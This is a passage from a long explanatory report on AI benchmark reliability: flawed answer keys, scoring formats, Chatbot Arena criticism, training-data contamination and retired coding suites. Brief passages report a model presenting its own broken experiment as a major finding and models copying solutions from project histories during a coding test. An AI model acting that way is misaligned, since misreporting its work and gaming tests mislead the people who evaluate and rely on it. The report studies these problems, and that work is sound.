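Those increases do not show that the removed questions were bad, because removing any questions that a model fails will raise its score. GPT-5.6-Sol's original 47.3 per cent is equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If none of those were among the 86 removed questions, its score on the remaining 116 would be 82 per cent. Removal alone could therefore explain the whole increase, even if all 86 questions were valid. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly and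 lost the point because the answer key was wrong. That may well be true, but the evidence for it is the students' judgement of each question, not the higher score.

The students' judgement was good but not perfect. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions, and they disagreed about 24 of them, so the team asked for a third review. The students could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them more likely to side with the model. Nobody examined the 104 questions on which the model had matched the answer key at least once, and some of those keys may be wrong too.

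A second part of the same project avoids most of these problems. CMT-Benchmark contains 50 questions that researchers wrote about condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The experts checked every question, including those the model had got right. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed only one, yet GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61 to 87 per cent. Repairs can make a question easier, since a newly stated assumption may also be a hint, but this is much stronger evidence that bad questions were lowering scores. Repairing the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam in the same way would be useful.

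If the students were right about all 86 questions, at least 43 per cent of the exam's text-only physics questions are faulty, far above the other estimates. The gap could reflect a real difference between subjects, since Zhai and colleagues also saw some of their largest gains in physics, or a stricter idea of what a question has to spell out. For the exam as a whole, a range from the organisers' 15 per cent to the 26 per cent implied by the revised scores seems reasonable. Outsiders can't check the exam's private questions, but these came from the same open call, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to be much better.

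### Automated audits and open repositories

Experts are expensive, so several groups have tried using AI to find flawed items. Wang and colleagues ran the largest such audit. An AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, read the instructions, the answer key or test, and the supporting files for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major problem, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of the tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1 per cent.

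The agent makes mistakes as well. When people checked 56 of the major problems it had reported, they fully agreed with 73 per cent and at least partly agreed with 91 per cent. If the 73 per cent rate held across all the tasks, about 19 per cent of tasks would have a confirmed major problem. The true figure could be higher, because the agent also misses some problems. The adjustment is rough because the checked problems came from only 12 well-known benchmarks.

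Few of the 168 benchmarks came from open calls. Most came from research teams that wrote or collected the tasks themselves, and flawed tasks are common in those benchmarks too, so crowdsourcing is not the only cause and may not be the main one. The type of task seems to matter more. The rate of major problems was 13 per cent in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, but 42 per cent in safety and alignment, where graders often have to judge long written answers.

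Some suites for AI agents keep their tasks in open repositories, where people can review them as programmers review code. Anyone can read a task, run it and propose a correction, which the maintainers then discuss and accept or reject in public. One such suite, Terminal-Bench 2, tests how well agents work by typing commands into a computer. Its maintainers proposed corrections to 22 tasks. Four needed only routine changes, such as more computing resources. Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems in the other 18.

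The AI agent audited the same suite without seeing those corrections, but it had records of other agents' attempts at the tasks, which tend to expose problems that the instructions and files don't. It found 14 of the 21 problems, or 17 with partial matches. It also reported problems in 11 tasks that the maintainers had not corrected. Wang and colleagues reviewed the seven most serious of those tasks by hand and fully confirmed 8 of the agent's 11 findings. The maintainers and the agent each caught errors that the other missed, so there is good reason to use both.

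Code is much easier to review than exam questions because reviewers can run the author's solution and see whether it passes the test. This immediately reveals mistakes such as a missing program. To check a question about medieval Hebrew pronunciation, a reviewer needs to know the subject or find somebody who does. However, running the author's solution shows only that the test accepts that solution. A test that rejects every other correct approach will look fine until someone tries a different one, so records of many agents' attempts are especially useful.

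Continuous correction makes scores harder to compare over time. Once the maintainers fix 22 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a higher score may come from better tasks rather than a better model. Maintainers can number each version and rerun older models after every important change. This is manageable for a small suite, but it gets expensive when a single task can take an agent hours, and developers sometimes withdraw the older models needed for the comparison.

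## Why easily scored tasks dominate

Comparing this year's models with last year's means running and marking the same suite many times, so organisers prefer marking that takes almost no effort. This helps explain why the best-known crowdsourced suites consist largely of questions with short, fixed answers. The usual argument is that an open call with hundreds of contributors needs a single submission format, that a suite with thousands of items needs easy marking, and that easy marking favours short answers that software can compare with a key. The suite therefore leaves out work that needs judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment is worth running.

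The argument is mostly right, but the submission format matters less than it seems to, and the decision to build a large suite matters more.

### One format for many contributors

Humanity's Last Exam uses only questions that are easy to score. According to Phan and colleagues, 24 per cent are multiple choice, with at least five options each. The rest are exact match, which means the model must produce a particular short answer, such as a number. The rules called for answers short enough for software to mark. They also prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations, so a historian could ask when two countries signed a treaty but not whether signing it was a mistake.

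A suite with a single format can still require long answers. ExpertCrowd-SWE has one format, and its solutions typically run to hundreds of lines of code. BIG-bench accepted more than one format, including programmatic tasks, in which a contributor's program queries the model and computes a score.

BIG-bench's more unusual tasks had little influence on how people later used the suite. Ye and colleagues removed the programmatic tasks before analysing BIG-bench's results, and three automatic metrics covered 93 per cent of the remaining records. A record is one model's score on one task with a given number of solved examples. The 93 per cent figure overstates how uniform the contributions were, because the programmatic tasks were the most likely exceptions. Other researchers filtered the suite similarly. BIG-bench Hard, for instance, kept only tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring.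 Even when an open call brings in unusual tasks, people who want convenient data may drop them later.

### The cost of marking

Marking a large suite by hand is expensive. If an expert took five minutes per answer, marking one model's answers to the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam would take about 208 hours and cost roughly $21,000 at $100 an hour. An AI company could easily pay that for a finished model but probably wouldn't for every experimental version, and most university groups couldn't pay it for a dozen models.

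Marking BIG-bench answers by hand would have been impractical. Ye and colleagues kept 56,143 records after excluding tasks with fewer than 100 examples, so the records cover more than five million answers. At one minute per answer, marking them would take over 90,000 hours, or more than 45 years of full-time work.

These costs come from the size of the suite, which the organisers choose. They want thousands of items so that they can cover many subjects and keep chance errors small, and an open call makes it easy to collect that many. If a suite had only a dozen tasks, the organisers could have the answers marked carefully.

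Easy scoring requires a result that a machine can check, but the answer doesn't have to be short. Software tests can check a long program in seconds, and a proof-checking program can verify a long formal proof. Much of programming and mathematics produces results that a machine can check, but very little of teaching or management does.

Language models have made automatic marking slightly more flexible. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether an answer matches the answer key, so a model can get credit for writing a fraction where the key has a decimal. But this method still requires a key, and for many tasks nobody can write one.

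Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares the preference for easily scored tasks to searching under a streetlight. Researchers want tests that they can run quickly, automatically and often, so they measure progress on clean, self-contained tasks and learn little about messy ones. The article's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it by early 2026, but AI's economic effects remained muted.

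GDPval doesn't quite fit this argument, because it doesn't depend on automatic marking. OpenAI built an automatic grader for it, but Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* quotes the company's researchers as saying that they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders." If GDPval overstates how much work AI can do, something other than the marking must be responsible, perhaps that its tasks come with clearer instructions than most real work does. Transformer also notes that representative tasks are hard to choose. A camp director might think of recreation work as managing activities and equipment, while someone at a city community centre might spend far more time on schedules and paperwork. Muted economic effects may also just mean that businesses adopt new tools slowly.

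Easy marking also affects which abilities improve. Epoch AI expects slower progress in writing than in coding, partly because developers find it hard to measure whether a model's writing has improved. In mathematics, developers can train a model on a huge number of problems and have software check every answer. Models may therefore improve fastest on the kinds of task that fill the suites, and a rising score may overstate their improvement on other tasks.

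### Whether right answers come from sound reasoning

In educational testing, reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result, and validity is whether the result means what people take it to mean. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) gives the example of a ten-word spelling test. Markers would agree on almost every score, but the scores would reveal little about how well a pupil writes. Suites with fixed answers have a similar weakness, since a model could in principle reach the right answer by luck or by a bad argument.

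Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for such cases in Humanity's Last Exam. They had three leading models each write numbered solutions to 79 of its multi-step physics questions, 237 solutions in all. Physicists checked most of the solutions for the first false step, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained at least one false step. Most of the errors did no harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. In one, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the model correctly said that a quantity would go down, but it had confused a resonance frequency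 with an amplitude, and both happen to fall.

So about 1 per cent of the right answers were lucky. The true figure for the whole exam is probably higher, because Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess, and corrected the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions. The people and models checking the solutions could also see the right answer, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors. Still, this is fairly good evidence that when a model answers a hard exact-match question correctly, it has usually reasoned its way to the answer. The bigger problem with fixed answers is that some work can't be turned into exact-match questions.

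### Rubrics, model markers and experts

A rubric lists the features that a good piece of work should have, so that a marker can tick each one that is present. Rubrics let a suite include essays, charts and research plans. Epoch AI used them to test whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from graphic design to short research articles.

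The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65 per cent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their word limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Such a report could earn a point each for a clear question, a tidy method and a good chart, even with a worthless conclusion.

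Organisers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the most important rubric items, or by failing any work that misses an essential one. But whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the important mistakes, and few people would have thought to include mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery.

Rubrics also need somebody to apply them, and a language model is the cheapest option. Yeadon and colleagues gave several models the physics solutions and asked whether each contained an error. Without the answer key, most did only a little better than chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, caught 73 per cent of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the sound ones.

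The models relied heavily on an answer key when they had one. In another part of the study, the researchers gave seven models solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as the certified correct one. The share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer. Fable 5's share fell from 83 per cent to 19 per cent. When the researchers paired sound solutions with a false key, the models flagged many more of them, usually claiming to have found a mistake in the middle of the reasoning.

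This matters little for Humanity's Last Exam, where the marker only has to check whether an answer matches the key, although any mistake in the key will carry over into the scores. It matters much more for essays or research plans, which have no reliable key, so the marker has to assess the work itself.

Human experts are better at this, and some projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, rely on human judges. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index's main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. This is much closer to what an employer wants to know than a count of correct short answers.

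But experts are expensive and they disagree, especially about reasoning. In a small pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86 per cent on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent on where the first error was. Physics is a favourable case, and agreement about the quality of a business plan would probably be lower. An organiser who wants a stable score therefore has good reason to ask only about final answers.

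### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena dispenses with both answer keys and paid markers. A visitor enters any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into ratings with a formula much like the one used for chess players. If model A has rating *R*ₐ and model B has rating *R*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a visitor prefers A is

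1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model 100 points ahead should win 64 per cent of the time, and one 400 points ahead should win 91 per cent. Software estimates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so the leaderboard can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time.

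The formula assumes that a single number can describe how much people like a model. If visitors prefer A's poems and C's code, the ranking depends on how many of them ask for poems that month. People also vote for answers they may not be able to check. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That seems right for specialist questions but goes a little far for others, since a visitor can run code or judge a joke.

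*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes the more serious accusation that the leaderboard favoured a few large companies. These companies could privately test many versions of a model and disclose only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The big companies also received far more of the voting data, with about 20 per cent going to OpenAI and 19 per cent to Google. In one experiment, access to such data improved results on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112 per cent in relative terms, which would take a score of 20 to about 42.

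LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a company that can test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the ones it doesn't release still has a strong incentive to game the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that LMArena also disputes that submitting several versions automatically gives a company an advantage.

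When a company tests many versions privately and releases the top scorer, part of its advantage is luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each private score has a random error of about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. That error won't affect the released model's rating if LMArena bases it only on new votes. But real versions differ, and a company that picks the top scorer also selects for whatever Arena voters like, perhaps a friendlier tone. That advantage lasts after release, so Willison's objection seems right.

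LMArena had a stronger case about some of the numbers. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9 per cent, not 8.8 per cent, because the lower figure left out downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. It also says that a claimed boost of more than 100 points from private testing came from numbers unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Neither correction shows whether private testing is fair.

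### Similar benchmark scores, different work

Epoch AI repeated its test of real work in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

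In the October results, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were also close on the index, and they tied on the real tasks at 65 per cent. If the two rounds were comparable, Fable improved on both measures. Astra improved on the index but got no better at Epoch AI's work, which a developer looking only at the index would have missed.

An average can also hide differences among benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Some of the 17-point gap may therefore reflect the mix of subjects rather than how the tasks were scored.

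The study is also small, and all its tasks come from one research organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff set the standard. An employer with different preferences, for example about charts, might rank the models differently. Even so, an exact-match question would rarely expose the mistakes the models made. They reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had difficulty identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which suggests they may be unreliable graders.

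### What fixed answers do well

Fixed answers are very useful for tracking models over time because they don't change, provided that testers also keep the prompt and the marking method the same. The date ten days before Christmas Eve of 1937 will always be 14 December, whereas the voters on Chatbot Arena change, and an expert who has seen a hundred excellent AI reports may mark the next one more harshly. Outsiders can also check a published answer key in a way they can't check a vote, which is how auditors found so many mistakes in Humanity's Last Exam.

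Problems with fixed answers can also be very hard. FrontierMath uses problems whose answers software can verify, and almost every model did poorly on its hardest tier until recently. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on that tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88 per cent. Over the same period, models from OpenAI and Anthropic each solved a longstanding problem posed by Paul Erdős. The benchmark captured a real improvement in mathematics even though its answers are short.

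Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. That is a sensible reading, and developers who want to know how well a model does research or office work need to test those tasks directly.

An open call could also help with that. Epoch AI suggests that people in many occupations try AI on their own tasks and report whether they would use the results. Contributors would supply their judgement as well as their questions. Their standards would differ, so the results would make a poor leaderboard. But a hundred accountants who each tried a model on last month's work could tell a developer a good deal about accounting that isn't in any answer key.

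## What happens when models train on published tasks

A published answer key helps outsiders find mistakes, but it can also end up in the data that developers use to train their next model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in training data. A contaminated model may still be able to do the work, but a high score is no longer good evidence that it can.

### How test items get into training data

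Most training data comes from the internet, and developers collect far too much of it to read. The simplest way for published tasks to get into that data is in a copied file, which a program downloads from a code repository along with millions of others. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) describes three other ways. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat test questions, often with worked solutions. Fine-tuning data, the examples that developers use to train a model further after its main training, can include questions in the same form as a test. Finally, a developer who wants a higher score can add the test on purpose.

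*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced some copies of benchmark questions to their origins. A question from BIG-bench Hard had spread because somebody quoted it as an example. Questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had reappeared in other tests and quizzes. The tasks in SWE-bench were already online because they came from public software projects.

An open call for original questions avoids that last problem. But hundreds of contributors still have the questions and solutions they wrote, and they may want to blog about the ones that every leading model failed to answer, which later models could then train on.

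### Searching for copies

When training data is public, anyone can search it for test items. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text so that they could find any exact phrase within seconds. They cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and counted how many of the pieces occurred in a given collection of text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 per cent of its pieces occurred and "clean" if fewer than 20 per cent did. The method is strict, because changing one word prevents a match for every piece that contains it. In a question with 40 pieces, changing two words in different places would usually be enough to stop it from counting as dirty.

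The team searched collections of text for up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 benchmarks. One collection, DCLM-baseline, was 17 terabytes of web text that researchers had filtered for training language models. It contained 27.7 per cent of the sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects whose scores developers have quoted for almost every major model. Across all the benchmarks, more than four fifths of the questions found in DCLM-baseline appeared with the right answer, in the test's own format.

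The crowdsourced suites looked much cleaner. Only 0.1 per cent of the sampled BIG-bench Hard questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, and 1.4 per cent in web pages from early 2025. Xu and colleagues found none of the 881 questions they checked from Humanity's Last Exam, but the exam had only just come out when the newest pages were collected. The search also covered mainly web pages, while BIG-bench's tasks are files in a code repository, which developers often collect separately.

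Most leading models' training data is secret, so outsiders have to test the models for signs that they trained on published tasks. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of 513 MMLU questions and prompted six models to fill it in. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14 per cent of the time. This suggests that some models may have trained on the questions, though some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series. The models also restored 47 per cent of the words hidden in the questions, but this is weak evidence because language models learn to predict words from context.

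Another method is to reword the questions and see whether scores fall. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe things indirectly, and the six models' accuracy fell by 7 points on average. But GPT-4o's own score rose by 9 points on ordinary paraphrases, so results from a sample of this size are clearly very noisy. *Task Contamination*, by Li and Flanigan, instead compares models' performance on datasets released at different times. A model that does much better on older datasets of equal difficulty was probably trained on them.

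### BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data

BIG-bench's files include a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere in ordinary text, so that developers can drop every document containing it from their training data. They can also use the string to check a trained model, because a model that can reproduce it must have trained on at least one document that included it.

BIG-bench's canary string did not keep the suite out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that portions of the suite were "inadvertently mixed into the training set". OpenAI discovered this during its contamination check and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. A canary string works only if developers know about it and choose to filter for it.

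jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) passes on a later test of GPT-4-base, the model before fine-tuning. It could reproduce the string, and it recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks, including one on simple arithmetic. The post concludes that models do so well on benchmarks because they trained on the test data. That goes too far in this case, since there was no BIG-bench score to inflate. For the school and professional exams in the same report, OpenAI also ran a version without the questions GPT-4 had seen and published the lower of the two scores.

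The contamination did more harm to forecasting, because it removed GPT-4, the most interesting new data point, from BIG-bench's series of results. GPT-4's scores would have been an excellent check on whether the earlier trends continued.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as later models that have also learned the BIG-bench string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* takes Gemini 3 Pro's recall of the string as a sign that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. That is possible, but a model could also learn the string without seeing any BIG-bench tasks, because other benchmarks have copied it and it appears in blog posts about evaluation.

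Google removes text containing benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string, according to a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini who replied under *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. This should catch a forum thread that quotes a question without the string, but it can't catch questions from a benchmark that Google didn't think to include. A canary filter might catch those, so developers should probably use both, as the commenter would have preferred.

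### Near-duplicates

Neither filter catches a question that somebody has thoroughly reworded and posted without the string. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues studied these cases in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that looks different from a test item but teaches a model enough to solve it. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that did the same job with different code.

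The researchers used Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They converted all its fine-tuning data and 1 per cent of its main training data into numerical representations of meaning, then found the closest matches to each test item. A language model judged which matches were real duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

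To see how much this matters, the team split several tests in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. The largest effect was on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, with just as large a gain on the half whose duplicates the model had never seen. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28 per cent. The model seems to have become better at MuSR without becoming better at solving mysteries in general. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

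This result undermines a common check for contamination, comparing a model's scores on seen and unseen items. In the MuSR experiment, that check would have shown almost no difference and missed a gain of about 20 points.

The other tests gave more mixed results. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on reworded duplicates barely raised the score, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it. On MBPP, duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points, but accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, also rose, from 55 to 67 per cent. These gains look more like improved programming ability than familiarity with one test. A model that learns to flatten lists by seeing many functions that do so would still satisfy most users. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training, but a test full of familiar tasks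 is a poor guide to how a model will perform on unfamiliar ones.

The team also tested a more realistic share of duplicates, 4 in 10,000 training examples. This rate came from MBPP, where about 40 per cent of the 0.1 per cent of training examples closest to a given item were true duplicates. At that rate, duplicates of half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in three models, compared with the same models trained on clean data. The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose exercises are so basic that any large collection of code will repeat them, but much less so for MuSR, because the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Part of the gap in Olmo 3 also arose because the clean model got worse during training. The experiment shows that a small share of duplicates can raise accuracy, but it doesn't show that a 10-point gain is typical.

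### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case of a public suite that lost its value partly through contamination, although it isn't crowdsourced. Each of its 500 tasks describes a real fault in a public Python project, and the model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

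In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious problems. Many hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned.

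That percentage applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which o3 tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the tasks o3 solved may also include some faulty ones. A model that solved every sound task and none of those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The leading score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so models had little room left to improve by solving sound tasks.

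The faulty tasks also exposed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't name. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, which it could know only from training.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced either the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so for one task when given only the task's identifier.

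OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the suite a model saw in training. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the leading score had gained in six months, but earlier models may have solved some of them too. OpenAI doesn't say how many successes depended on recall, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better ability. Its decision still seems right, because with so few sound tasks left to solve, even a little recall could determine which model came first.

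### Why prediction suffers more than ranking

Contamination does not have to change the order of models to ruin a forecast. Suppose a public suite has 1,000 items, and developers release three generations of models, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before. If a model gets a share *a* of unseen items right, has seen a share *s* of the suite, and answers every seen item correctly, its score is

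*s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

The first generation came out before the suite did. By the time of the second and third, copies had spread across the web.

| Generation | Accuracy on unseen items (%) | Share of items seen (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 45 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Third | 50 | 30 | 65 |

The suite ranks the generations correctly. But true accuracy rose by 5 points each time, while the score rose by 10.5 points and then by 14.5. An analyst would see progress speeding up and might add another 14.5 points to forecast a score of 79.5 for the fourth generation. If the real trend continued, that generation's true accuracy would be 55 per cent.

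If the fourth generation had seen half the suite, it would score 77.5, and the analyst would think the forecast had been right. If its developer had cleaned the training data properly, it would score 55, and people would think that models had become less capable. The first three generations would have scored 40, 46 and 58 even if ability had not improved.

Rankings are more reliable than raw scores as long as the models have seen similar shares of the suite. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50 and 60 per cent, and each has seen 30 per cent of the items. If they answer every seen item correctly, they would score 65 and 72. The gap shrinks, but the better model still ranks first. The order can change if their exposure differs a lot. A model with a true accuracy of 55 per cent that had seen only a tenth of the suite would score 59.5 and rank below the 50 per cent model, which scored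 65.

A change in exposure over time therefore throws off a forecast, even if models of the same period are exposed similarly enough that their ranking stays correct. For a public suite, some change is likely. The searches by Xu and colleagues found no questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, in the two older collections, but found 0.9 per cent of them in one crawl from early 2025 and 2 per cent in the next. Between the same two crawls, the share for GSM8K fell from 5.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Each crawl captures only part of the web, but copies of a popular test are much more likely to accumulate than to disappear.

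If developers published the share of test items in their training data, analysts could correct scores for it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recommends that developers either report this overlap whenever they publish results on public tests or release the training data. In the example, an analyst who knew that the third generation had seen 30 per cent of the items could calculate (0.65 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) to get the true score of 50 per cent. Real corrections would be rougher, because models sometimes fail questions they have seen, and near-duplicates in the training data can improve their answers to the rest. But even a rough figure for overlap would show whether exposure was rising.

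### Rewriting old questions

Good test questions are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. It would be much cheaper to have software reword old questions so that a model could no longer rely on memory.

Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of rewriting benchmark questions, using five benchmarks and ten models. They started with models that showed no sign of having seen the benchmarks, then trained them on the original questions. A good rewrite needs fidelity, meaning that a model gets the same questions right and wrong in both versions before this training. It also needs resistance, meaning that the training doesn't change which rewritten questions the model gets right. Both are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the results match on every question.

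None of the 20 methods both kept fidelity high and significantly improved resistance on every benchmark where the team tried it. On MMLU, after heavy contamination, the unchanged questions had a resistance of 0.85. Swapping in synonyms raised resistance only to 0.86, though fidelity stayed high at 0.94. Using a model to write new questions that analysed the same concepts raised resistance to 0.96, but fidelity fell to 0.67, meaning that a clean model's result changed on a third of the questions. One heavy rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

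One exception was RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places. Translating its questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96 and kept fidelity at 0.96, but the same translation barely raised resistance on MMLU. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may be less affected by harmless changes in wording, which would improve fidelity. For now, organisers who rewrite a suite should treat it as a new test and check every item again.

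### Replacing a suite

The most direct remedy is to use new questions, which work best when contributors write them after the model's training data cutoff. An open call can supply these questions regularly if people keep contributing. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend drawing test items at random from a growing pool, so that no fixed set has time to spread.

Replacement can go wrong quickly, though. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder suite, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. With that many broken tasks, a score of 80 per cent looks suspicious, although some of them had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass.

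The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The models looked up these answers during the test, so strictly speaking this isn't contamination, but fresh tasks need protection against such copying too.

Each replacement also interrupts the record. A score of 80 per cent on one suite followed by 23 per cent on another does not show a trend, because the suites contain different tasks. Developers can connect the two records by running older models on both suites, but only if those models had not seen much of the old suite.

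### What secrecy costs

Keeping items private protects them for longer. Most of ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks are private for this reason, and Vrdoljak and colleagues also checked every task for overlap with 93 public datasets. A fixed private set is especially useful for forecasting, because organisers can give the same items to each new generation of models without the answers spreading across the web. But testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company, and organisers have to trust it not to train on them.

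Keeping tasks secret means that fewer people can find mistakes like those in Humanity's Last Exam. Secrecy is also awkward for a crowdsourced project that reviews tasks in an open repository. Every useful discussion of a faulty task helps to explain the solution, and the discussion can enter the training data along with the task.

Organisers can reduce this drawback by inviting a few outside experts to check private items under a confidentiality agreement, publishing a representative sample, and releasing the rest when they retire the suite. For items that must be public, OpenAI suggests password protection, which stops automatic collectors. It takes almost no effort and is only a small nuisance for reviewers, so organisers have little reason not to use it. They can also add a canary string in case somebody posts the unlocked files.

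## How long a suite can tell the best models apart

Even a suite that nobody has trained on stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the five best models of 2025 scored between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent, a difference of at most five problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies saturation in 60 benchmarks, including MATH-500.

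### Saturation, plateaus and mastery

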